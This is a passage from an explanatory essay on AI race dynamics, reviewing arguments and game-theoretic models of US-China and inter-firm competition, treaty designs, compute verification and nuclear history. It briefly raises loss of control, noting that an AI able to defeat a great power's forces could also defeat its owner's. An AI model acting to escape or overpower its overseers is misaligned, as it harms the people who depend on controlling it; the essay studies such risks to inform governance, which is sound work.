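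A race would increase this risk because it is faster and easier to build AGI without regard for safety. Developers would have less time to learn how to control their systems and would move staff and money from safety research to making models more capable. More secrecy would make it harder for them to learn from each other's mistakes. The least cautious developer might also decide the outcome for everyone, a problem researchers call the unilateralist's curse. If ten developers could run a dangerous system and nine held back, the tenth might go ahead because it had underestimated the danger.

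### Turning the racers' beliefs against racing

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, starts from the two beliefs that motivate a race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. It argues that if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous. The argument is meant to answer people who want to race and might dismiss these dangers as speculation.

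If China knows that an American superintelligence would leave it defenceless, it has a reason to attack before the Americans finish. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways in which the United States might avoid this:

- China might not understand what is at stake. But then China would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either.
- The United States might keep its project secret. But it would have to hide enormous data centres, their electricity use, their suppliers and the movements of researchers.
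- China might hold back because it expected to win. But it would expect that only in a very close race, which would leave the United States no lead to spend on safety.

Better security against spies would protect the American lead, but if China could not steal the model, it would have more reason to attack.

The same beliefs imply that losing control of AI would be more dangerous. An AI that could defeat a great power's armed forces could also defeat its owner's. A decisive lead would require sudden progress, which would leave researchers very little time to develop new ways of controlling AI.

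This is a strong argument against Aschenbrenner, who holds both beliefs. It has little force against someone who wants more chips, factories and drones but does not expect superintelligence to be decisive. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. They also assume that leaders are well informed and put their country's survival first. A leader who wrongly believed they could control superintelligence would still race.

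### Racing and safety research

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also argue on the racers' own terms, but they say more about safety research. They and Rendall later wrote the paper on the three dangers, so the two papers are not independent support for the same conclusion.

One argument for international rules uses a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer has a safety range, meaning the most capable AI it can build or release safely, and a capability frontier, meaning the most capable AI it has built or released so far. Its AI is safe as long as the frontier stays within the range. Safety research extends the range, and testing shows the developer where the frontier and the range are. If the frontier is about to leave the range, the developer has to stop. A developer that can't stop because of competition gains little from a test that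 reveals danger, so racing reduces the value of the safety work it has already done.

Racing also leaves less time for such work. If development goes twice as fast, safety researchers have half as much time to learn from each generation of models before a more capable one arrives. Doubling safety staff and compute might not make up for the lost time, because extra people do not always make an experiment finish sooner, and a developer under pressure would be tempted to assign them to improving its models instead.

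Advocates of racing reply that safety researchers need the most capable models, both to study and to use as assistants, so slowing AI would slow safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept part of this, but answer that learning to make AI do what its users intend would remove only one of five dangers. A ruler could still use obedient AI to seize power, a rival could start a preventive war, a series of disruptions could wear down institutions until they collapsed, and people could gradually hand so many decisions to AI that they lost control of their societies. Laws and agreements are needed against these dangers, and better models do not make legislatures work faster.

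Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma and change its payoffs in three steps. Each row below gives one state's payoffs, with higher numbers being better.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who want to race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
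| Doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Counting the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In the first two rows, racing gives a state a higher payoff whatever its rival does. In the third, a state that was certain its rival would hold back would get 3 whether it raced or held back, but with any doubt it would do better by racing. Only the last row is a trust game. There, holding back has the higher average payoff if the state thinks the chance of its rival also holding back is more than one in three.

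The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes, but the dangers of racing and the doubts about domination are not enough to produce a trust game. The payoff for mutual restraint must also rise from 3 to 5, on the grounds that cooperation and deterrence would reduce the dangers of AI. Someone who thinks agreements between the powers will fail has no reason to accept that increase. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race. They think no rival is certain to, and that each state can influence the other. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

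### China's case

Chinese officials talk about danger too, but they put more weight on who gets to use AI and who writes the rules. In July 2026, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, according to The Indian Express' *In China's creation of new global AI body*. His audience widely understood this as criticism of American chip controls. He proposed four principles: open collaboration, safety under human oversight, respect for cultural diversity, and governance through the United Nations. *China positions itself as a leader in global AI governance*, from Kenya's state broadcaster KBC, noted that Western-backed AI principles contain similar themes.

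The day before the conference opened, 29 countries, including China and Russia, signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. Xi presented it as a response to developing countries' needs and promised them 5,000 training places over five years. Guterres attended and told the conference that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua.

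The complaint about access has some basis. In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company had to restrict foreigners' access to them. A country that depends on American AI could reasonably fear that Washington would use safety as an excuse to cut it off.

WAICO also serves China's interests. Analysts told Reuters that China wants to help write the rules and gain influence by offering cheaper models that anyone can download, according to Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*. Officials and engineers who train on Chinese systems may later buy them. The organisation also competes with Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of minerals, chips and AI infrastructure. India joined Pax Silica in February 2026 but did not join WAICO.

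Critics see a contradiction in China's position, because it calls for governance through the United Nations but founded WAICO outside the UN system, as China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reported. *WAICO* (2026), a column in the Mexican magazine Expansión, argues that China's new organisations put state sovereignty first and so leave less room for international pressure on governments that abuse human rights. It also warns that rival Chinese and American groups could produce incompatible standards for safety, data protection and liability.

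WAICO cannot restrain a race between the United States and China, because the United States is not a member. Britain, Japan, South Korea and the European Union also stayed out. WAICO's declared work covers standards, safety frameworks, sharing technology and training, but not inspecting members' data centres. It might give poorer countries better access to AI, but that would not reassure Washington about what Chinese developers are training.

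### Four kinds of agreement

An agreement that could restrain the leading powers would have to limit what they do, and proposals for such limits take four main forms.

| Design | What states would promise | What others would have to check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding red lines | Never to use AI in certain ways, such as launching nuclear weapons without a human decision | Software and military procedures | A state can change its software after inspectors leave |
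| Inspection agency | To declare large data centres and follow common safety rules | Chips, sites and training runs | Inspectors may learn military or commercial secrets |
| Moratorium on superintelligence | Not to train AI beyond an agreed limit | Every site that could exceed the limit | Nobody knows exactly where the danger begins |
| Joint international project | To do the most advanced work together and nowhere else | That nobody runs a rival project | Members must share control of very powerful AI |

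Red lines suit the legal argument best, because they concern how people use AI. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman warn against making them too broad. They think a treaty covering all AI would fail, because military and civilian systems are almost indistinguishable, and suggest separate agreements on areas such as autonomous drones and biological weapons.

An inspection agency would allow AI development to continue. Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed one for superintelligence in 2023. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states have not diverted declared nuclear material to weapons. The comparison is imperfect because AI chips have many more uses than uranium, and anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them. But an agency could directly address the pressure to cut safety, because if every developer has to run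 the same tests, none falls behind by running them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if developers lose more by breaking the rules than by following them, cautious developers gain a competitive advantage.

Both sides could object that a moratorium would favor the other. China would have to stop while it had fewer advanced chips, and the United States would give China time to make more. Advocates can answer that nobody has superintelligence yet, so a ban would treat everyone alike, unlike the nuclear treaty of 1968, which let five states keep their weapons. Both countries could also keep improving and selling AI below the limit. These answers do not fully address China's concern, because the country with more chips could restart faster if the agreement collapsed. China would probably ask for limits on American stockpiles or for better access to chips, and Washington would resist both.

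A joint project would end the race between its members by giving them a single laboratory. American officials proposed similar international control of atomic energy in 1946, but the proposal failed. But whoever gained control of the laboratory would have no rival strong enough to resist them, so the members would need to agree in advance on who could give orders to its AI.

None of these designs binds states that don't join. This may be less of a problem at first, because only a few rich states with access to advanced chips could attempt to build superintelligence, and members could refuse to supply chips to non-members. An agreement between the United States, China and the main chipmaking countries would cover most of the danger. Non-members would become a bigger problem as the necessary computing power became cheaper.

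If the powers cannot agree on any limits, they could still share safety research. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligence, and that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But some research that makes AI easier to control also makes it more useful, so governments would hesitate to share all of it.

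### How states could check

Most proposals for limiting frontier AI rely on controlling compute, because inspectors could find chips and buildings more easily than algorithms.

Inspectors would begin by counting chips. Few factories can make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could record each chip's serial number as it left the factory and track who bought it. They could then use each country's total to estimate the most AI training it could do. The count would miss smuggled chips, chips from undeclared factories and chips bought before the register began. It would probably also leave out gaming chips, which are less suitable for training, though a determined developer could use them in large numbers.

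The next step is to find the large data centres and compare them with the register. The largest use as much electricity as a city, and satellites can photograph their buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. A state can use satellites without its rival's permission, and Katzke and Futerman note that this reveals only what rivals could already find out. But the images cannot show what the chips are doing, and a developer might spread its training across many smaller sites.

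Inspectors would then visit, and could match serial numbers to the register, read electricity meters and look at how cables connect the chips, since training one very large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data quickly. They would learn little about what the chips were doing a month earlier, and they might see other things that the host country wants to keep secret. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because monitoring thorough enough to reassure a rival often reveals military secrets.

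Katzke and Futerman think this problem is manageable for superintelligence because a superintelligence project would look different from most civilian AI and states could keep it away from military systems. That is doubtful while private companies build frontier models for sale, because a company training its next commercial product may use the same kind of data centre and much the same methods as a project aiming at superintelligence.

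The last step is to check what a training run did. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in which chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, and the developer would keep a record of its code and data. Inspectors would choose a short stretch of training between two snapshots, repeat it and see whether they got the same result. If they did not, the developer's record would be false or incomplete. The method would miss training on chips that save no snapshots, as well as improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as giving a model better tools or more computing time for each problem. It would not show whether the model was dangerous, so inspectors would have to test that separately.

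Together these steps would make cheating slow. Suppose an agreement bans a training run that would take 100,000 chips three months. A cheat with 5,000 hidden chips would need about five years for the same run, and during that time a satellite, an auditor or an employee might expose the project.

Better algorithms would gradually weaken this protection. If the computing power needed for the same result halved each year, a cheat who waited three years could finish the run on those 5,000 chips in under eight months. The parties could lower the limit every year, but it would eventually cover universities and ordinary businesses. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think frontier AI may continue to need large, visible data centres. Rendall and colleagues expect that people will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Both could be right, because the most advanced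 models may need ever more chips even as the number needed to reach any given level of danger falls. Limits on compute would then only delay superintelligence, and their value would depend on how researchers and governments used the time.

Detection also has to lead to a response. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that there are few concrete proposals for enforcement and mention severe economic sanctions as a starting point. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that states should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike. Katzke and Futerman think the prospect of conflict may be enough to deter cheating without such a policy, but that deterrent relies on the danger of war they want to avoid.

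If inspectors discover a violation years before the cheating can succeed, the other side can impose sanctions or restart its own programme. With only a few weeks' warning, it may have to choose between accepting defeat and attacking. Aschenbrenner's objection that a treaty would be unstable is therefore strongest when warning times are short, and better algorithms would shorten them.

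## What formal models say about racing and safety

Both sides of this debate make claims about incentives, for instance that a country with a large lead can take precautions without falling behind, or that nobody can slow down while a rival speeds up. Economists, philosophers and political scientists examine such claims with formal models, in which they specify what each player can do and what each outcome is worth, then calculate what self-interested players would choose. Nearly all the models of AI races assume that precautions slow a developer down, so they cannot prove that competition reduces safety. They can show when it would and what would weaken the effect.

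### Racing to the precipice

Much of the later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In this model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

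The number μ measures how much ability matters compared with taking risks. If μ is large, teams usually differ so much in ability that cutting safety rarely changes who wins. If μ is close to zero, the teams are almost equally able and the least careful one wins, so they all abandon precautions.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory.

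Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all have chosen the same safety level s. One team considers lowering its safety by a small amount ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so s = μ/(en).

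If each team knows only its own capability, x, weak teams take the biggest risks. If every team knows everyone's capability, only the gap between the two most capable teams (Δ in the table) matters. The leader can choose a safety level as high as Δ/e. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own safety far enough to overtake.

| What teams know | Safety level (at most 1) | Chance of disaster if μ is small | Chance of disaster if μ is larger |
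|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en), for μ < en | 0 |
| Only their own | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)], for μ < en − e + 1 | (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)μⁿ] |
| Everyone's | Δ/e for the leader | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)], for μ < e | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)μⁿ] |

Setting μ to 2 gives these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody's capability known | Only their own | Everyone's |
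|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, because each is less likely to win and so has less to lose from making its own AI riskier. Information about capabilities also tends to increase the danger, because a team that learns it is weak takes more risk, and a leader that sees a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead.

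Knowing rivals' capabilities and adding more teams generally raise the risk of disaster, but each can also lower it. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and μ of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78 percent if teams know only their own capability and 67 percent if they know everyone's. If μ is 5 and teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the chance from 3 percent to about 1 percent, because the winner of a larger field is more likely to be a strong team that took few risks.

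The percentages are not forecasts, since nobody can measure enmity or μ for real laboratories. The model also exaggerates the temptation to race in one respect, because a disaster in the model is never worse for a team than total defeat. Many people who worry about superintelligence think a disaster would be far worse.

### More firms and less safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

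They also find that a firm that achieves AGI can expect to gain only if the number of competing firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Wioletta Dziuda explained why in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A firm that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe that another firm caused, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. This could explain why some company leaders warn of disaster while spending billions of dollars on the technology, though a wish to impress investors or burden rivals with regulation could also explain it.

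Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but when there are fewer firms than the critical number, it can also lower the risk, because firms spend part of the extra on safety. A limit on computing power could therefore make a race between two or three laboratories more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that mergers, a cautious public project and binding commitments could help. If one firm can convince the others that it will go slowly, they slow down too.

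Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, is less hopeful about restraint by one firm. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories during a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, when the laboratories race, the takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Under a common rule that serves their joint interest, it lasts 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 percent. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, the others slow down by less, and the risk falls much less than under the common rule.

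In Gan's model, laboratories move too fast because each wants to win the commercial prize and each bears only part of the danger it creates. Competition for the prize accounts for about 65 percent of the difference in risk, or 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75. Safety spending alone does not remove either cause. Requiring every racing laboratory to devote a quarter of its compute to safety would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to about 54 percent. Gan expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, to do little to slow the race because it provides for safety audits but does not limit speed.

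These numbers depend heavily on Gan's starting assumptions. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories put half their compute into research, then set how strongly they compete for the prize so that the model would produce that share. The model shows how much competition would matter if laboratories behaved this way, but it isn't evidence that they do.

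### Two states decide whether to race

Roussel and colleagues apply similar reasoning to states and a moratorium on superintelligence. They measure the cost of catastrophe separately from the cost of losing, so a government can fear disaster more than defeat. The following simplified illustration uses their formulas with two equally capable states, each of which either races or pauses to make its AI as safe as possible:

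- If both race or both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of winning.
- If only one races, it wins 90 percent of the time.
- A winner that raced causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time. A winner that paused never does.
- Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a rival whose AI is safe is worth 0. A catastrophe costs each state C, whoever causes it.

If both states pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. If only one races, it has a 76.5 percent chance (0.9 × 0.85) of a safe win, and the other has a 10 percent chance. Both face a 13.5 percent chance (0.9 × 0.15) that the racing state causes a catastrophe. If both race, each has a 42.5 percent chance of a safe win, and the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent.

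| Payoff to one state | Its rival pauses | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **It pauses** | 0.5 | 0.1 − 0.135C |
| **It races** | 0.765 − 0.135C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

Against a rival that pauses, racing is better if 0.765 − 0.135C is more than 0.5, which means that C must be below 0.265/0.135, or about 2. Against a rival that races, racing is better if 0.425 − 0.15C is more than 0.1 − 0.135C, which means that C must be below 0.325/0.015, or about 22. This gives three ranges:

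- **C below about 2:** Racing is better whatever the rival does, as in a prisoner's dilemma.
- **C between about 2 and 22:** Mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable, as in a trust game.
- **C above about 22:** Pausing is better whatever the rival does.

The upper limit is so high because pausing once the rival is racing reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 15 to 13.5 percent, while cutting the chance of a safe win from 42.5 to 10 percent.

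In the middle range, the worse a state thinks a catastrophe would be (the higher C is), the less it needs to trust its rival before pausing. If C is 3, it should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 67 percent likely to pause. That threshold falls to 38 percent if C is 5 and 14 percent if C is 10.

### Which assumptions matter most

Changing one assumption at a time shows how sensitive these limits are.

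| Change to the example | Racing is always better if C is below | Pausing is always better if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.0 | 22 |
| A safe loss is worth 0.5 instead of 0 | 0.5 | 10 |
| A lone racer wins 60% of the time instead of 90% | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| A catastrophe harms only the state that causes it | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| A winner that paused causes a catastrophe 10% of the time | 7.0 | 67 |

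A smaller prize for winning makes restraint easier. Losing safely would be worth much more than 0 if the loser could still buy or copy most of the benefits, or if its nuclear weapons kept it secure, as Fearon expects. Someone who expects the winner to dominate the world has to fear catastrophe much more before a pause makes sense.

The result changes most with how much speed a state gains by cutting safety. If a state that races alone wins only 60 percent of the time, pausing is better even when a catastrophe is only half as bad as a win is good. If precautions don't slow a state down, racing has no advantage, because each state has an even chance of winning whatever either does. The argument that competition harms safety thus depends heavily on the empirical claim that careful developers fall behind. That claim is more plausible for long tests before release than for safety work that also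 helps sales.

Racing is more attractive when a catastrophe would harm every country, because staying out of the race then gives a cautious state very little protection. If the catastrophe harmed only the country that caused it, a cautious state could stay safe by not racing.

In the last row, a pause lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15 percent to 10 percent, instead of making AI completely safe, and both limits more than triple.

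A developer might also benefit from taking precautions because it can learn from a rival's mistakes. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that the advantages of being first can lead firms to deploy AI too early, especially when their systems share the same technology. But firms may also wait for a rival to experiment first, and then too few enter the market. Competition need not make every firm hurry, particularly when the first product is likely to fail in a way that others can learn from.

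### When one state is ahead

Now suppose the two states are unequal. The stronger one wins 90 percent of the time when both race or both pause, and racing multiplies a state's odds by the same factor as before. The weaker state then wins half the time if it races alone.

The leader has no reason to race against a laggard that pauses, because it will probably win anyway and racing would only add danger. This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a large lead lets the leader be cautious. But the laggard is now more tempted to race, because racing raises its chance of winning from 10 percent to 50 percent. It will race against a cautious leader unless C is above 4.3. If the leader expects this, it races too, unless C is above 3.5.

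A lead therefore makes restraint more secure when both governments greatly fear a catastrophe, and less likely when they fear it only moderately. If C is 3, two equal states could settle on a mutual pause, while the unequal states both race. If C is 10, the equal states might still race out of mistrust, while the unequal states both pause, because the leader would hold back even if the laggard raced, and the laggard knows this.

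Between 3.5 and 4.3, the leader pauses and the laggard races. Roussel and colleagues call this Subversion, one of four "strategic worlds" in their model. In Preemption both states race, and in Safe Harmony both pause. In Trust, both racing and both pausing are stable outcomes.

In the model, uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence also favours a pause, because a state that cuts safety is then less sure of winning. At one level of uncertainty, a lone racer of equal ability wins 82 percent of the time, and pausing is always better once C exceeds about 9. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the racer's win rate to 68 percent and the threshold for C to about 2. So a government that is confident in its technical plan may be more inclined to race than one that is unsure.

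Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions for a moratorium currently appear limited, but they argue that those conditions are becoming more common because experts, the public and governments see more danger in AI than they did in 2023. However, governments that fear AI more may also be more afraid of losing the race, and in the paper's model, fear of losing makes a pause harder.

### Does a worse disaster deter a race?

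In the worked example, both states pause if the catastrophe is bad enough. Two other models produce different results because they are based on different assumptions about a rival.

In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries developing AGI. Each proceeds either at a baseline pace or at an accelerated pace with less attention to risk. The first to finish receives a payoff of A and the second receives B. If either country accelerates, both lose c. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a probability x of finishing first, where x is less than one half.

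Suppose that finishing first is worth A, finishing second is worth B, and the slower country has a probability x of finishing first. Accelerating against a cautious rival then raises a country's expected benefit by (0.5 − x)(A − B). The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is more than c, the shared loss from accelerating, and in what RAND calls a coordination game and other authors call a trust game if it is less. For example, if A is 10, B is 4 and x is 20 percent, the gain is 0.3 × 6, or 1.8, so mutual caution is stable when c is more than 1.8.

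Mutual acceleration also remains stable however large c becomes. Both countries suffer the loss c as soon as either accelerates, so a country whose rival is already accelerating adds nothing to its own loss by joining in. Abraham and colleagues note that the game would change if two accelerating countries created more danger than one. They show that fear can make an agreement possible, but governments still need a way to reassure each other.

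The economist David Tan doubts that fear of catastrophe deters countries once a race is under way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) compares the country that deploys AGI first with the one that follows. Let V be the value of AGI, π the chance that it is safe, D the damage to each country if it is not, and I the cost of deploying it. If the winner takes everything, the leader expects πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower expects −(1 − π)D. The expected damage is the same in both, so it cancels when a country compares them. Leading is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

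If V = 60, π = 0.5, D = 100 and I = 10, the leader expects 30 − 50 − 10 = −30 and the follower expects −50. Both expect to lose, but the leader loses less, so each country tries to deploy first. Tan calls the range of values in which this happens the "suicide region", which here runs from V = 20 to V = 120. If D doubles to 200, the lower end stays at 20 and the upper end rises to 220, so a worse disaster makes the region larger without discouraging anyone from deploying.

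The effect is stronger if a country believes it is more careful than its rival, because it then also has a moral reason to hurry, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". Suppose it thinks its own AGI has a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 percent. With D = 100, deploying first is worth an additional 10, which covers the whole cost of deployment. Both countries can believe they are the more careful one, though at least one of them must be wrong.

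Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which a country that does not attack can expect to survive. The follower in his model cannot protect itself by waiting, because Tan assumes the other country will then deploy an equally dangerous system. The worked example gives the same result if a lone racer always wins. The chance of catastrophe against a racing rival is then 15 percent whether a state races or pauses, so C cancels out and pausing never becomes the better reply.

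RAND's model describes governments that have not yet decided whether to accelerate, whereas Tan's describes governments that each assume the other will. The models therefore differ on whether one side's restraint can still change what the other does. Neither model can settle that question, and the answer may differ between the start of a race and its last few weeks.

Tan's remedies also depend on who is racing. One is to make whoever deploys unsafe AGI liable for twice D. A government could threaten a company with that liability, but no court could impose it on a great power. The other is to share the prize. With V left open and the other numbers as above, the follower would have to receive about 45 percent of the benefits to close the suicide region, so a state would have to trust its rival to hand over almost half the gains after winning.

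### Near and distant prizes

In a second version of RAND's model, the two countries choose repeatedly, so they can change course as AI develops. In each round, there is some chance that AGI arrives and ends the game. Until then, they earn ordinary returns from their AI.

Suppose, with the same numbers as before, that the shared harm from acceleration is 1. Accelerating then offers a net gain of 0.8 if AGI arrives. If the chance of arrival is 50 percent in each round, mutual caution is stable only if steady development earns at least 0.8 more per round than accelerating alone. At 10 percent, 0.09 more is enough. Restraint is therefore easier when AGI seems distant, provided careful development pays better in the meantime. It may pay better if accidents drive customers away, but not if the fastest developer also wins the most business. Countries can also threaten to accelerate permanently if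 their rival does, but the threat works only if they can detect the rival's acceleration.

*To Regulate or Not* (2020), by the computer scientist The Anh Han and colleagues, reaches a related conclusion using an evolutionary model in which developers tend to copy whichever behaviour has been more successful. When a developer can achieve supremacy soon, those who ignore safety tend to win, which harms society if the risk is high. When supremacy is distant, caution can spread without regulation, and under some conditions developers become more cautious than is best for society. The case for strict rules is therefore strongest when supremacy is near and the risk is high. Telling a rival that AGI is imminent makes racing look more urgent.

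### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues modeled a race in which teams choose a safety level once and cannot respond to what others do. They found that information usually makes such a race more dangerous, which seems to count against inspections. In later models without this restriction, information often makes the race safer.

*Information Hazards in AI Races*, by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, starts from the same trade-off between performance and safety and examines states or firms that are uncertain about each other's abilities. Roussel and colleagues cite it to support the conclusions that rivals are most tempted to cut corners when the race is close, and that a smaller advantage for the winner makes a mutual pause easier to sustain.

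*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at every moment while watching each other's progress. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and a disaster can happen only while the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of it. The firms can slow down without signing an agreement. In one equilibrium, a leader that has gone too far ahead of safety pauses until safety or its rival catches up. As in the worked example, firms always race if the danger is low, may either race or slow down if it is intermediate, and slow down if it is high. If a firm can hide new capabilities for a time, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

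An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that can stop developing AI but cannot start again. It finds that if each firm sees immediately when its rival stops, competition pushes AI only up to a definite limit. If firms notice too slowly, both may continue until disaster, because a firm that stops gains nothing until its rival notices and stops too.

Faster detection does not always help, however. Suppose each firm also suspects that its rival is irrational and will never stop. If that suspicion is strong, both race until disaster, whatever they can observe. If it is moderate, better detection can at first make things worse, because each firm loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Stopping first makes sense again only when detection becomes fast enough. Fudenberg and Koh modeled firms but suggest that the model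 may also apply to the United States and China.

These results are consistent because knowing how capable a rival is differs from knowing what it is doing. A leader who learns that a rival is close behind can be frightened into cutting safety, while one who learns that the rival has stopped has a reason to stop too. Ideally, an agreement would let inspectors confirm that a training run had ended without learning how capable the resulting model was. That may be difficult, since the size and length of a training run also indicate what a model can do.

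### What the models leave out

Nobody knows the real values of the numbers that determine the outcome. Roussel and colleagues took the 15 percent chance of catastrophe from surveys of experts, who disagree widely. The harm of a catastrophe relative to the benefit of winning is even harder to estimate, because it depends on how leaders value human survival, their country's independence and their own hold on power. A leader who expected to lose office or be killed after a defeat might accept risks that most citizens would refuse. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries agree about the benefits and risks, so their model does not cover a case where Washington thinks C is 30 and Beijing thinks it is 1.

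Most of the models of rivalry between states treat a country as one decision-maker. But a president faces elections, agencies compete for budgets, and legislators represent districts that want or fear data centres. Roussel and colleagues point out that a US government on a four-year election cycle may make short-term choices that conflict with the country's long-term interest. A leader might want a pause but fail to get the legislature, the armed forces and the companies to accept one. Domestic divisions can also slow a race, for example when local opposition delays the construction of data centres.

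The biggest gap in these models is that they do not cover firms and states racing at the same time. RAND's model assumes that governments set the pace and companies follow, although American companies largely set their own. Gan's model and the one by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues cover competition among firms but leave out foreign governments. A rule that works in one kind of race may fail in the other. If the three laboratories in Gan's model were all American and followed the common rule, a Chinese laboratory of equal ability that ignored it could finish more than four years ahead of them. If Washington exempted its laboratories for that reason, they would go back to racing each other.

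## What earlier technology races show

Unlike formal models, which show what states would do under certain assumptions, history shows what they actually did. But it has few examples of great powers racing for a technology that could destroy them, and the nuclear arms race is the closest precedent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe warn against generalising from a single case.

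### What the atomic monopoly won

Only the United States had nuclear weapons from the summer of 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Those four years are a test of whether leading in a powerful technology decides contests between great powers.

The American nuclear monopoly brought some benefits. The bomb probably hastened Japan's surrender, though historians dispute how much, because the Soviet Union entered the war against Japan in the same week. The monopoly made American leaders more comfortable cutting their armed forces from about 12 million to about 1.5 million by 1947. It may also have made Stalin more careful. Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin from June 1948 to May 1949 but did not shoot down the aircraft supplying the city.

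The American nuclear monopoly didn't prevent the Berlin blockade, the Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948 or Soviet control of Poland and Hungary. In mid-1948 the United States had only about 50 bombs, all unassembled, and a large team needed about two days to put each one together. Destroying Soviet cities might not have stopped the Soviet army from overrunning western Europe. President Truman was also reluctant to use the bomb again. A more ruthless leader might have gained more from the same lead, which supports the claim that it matters who leads.

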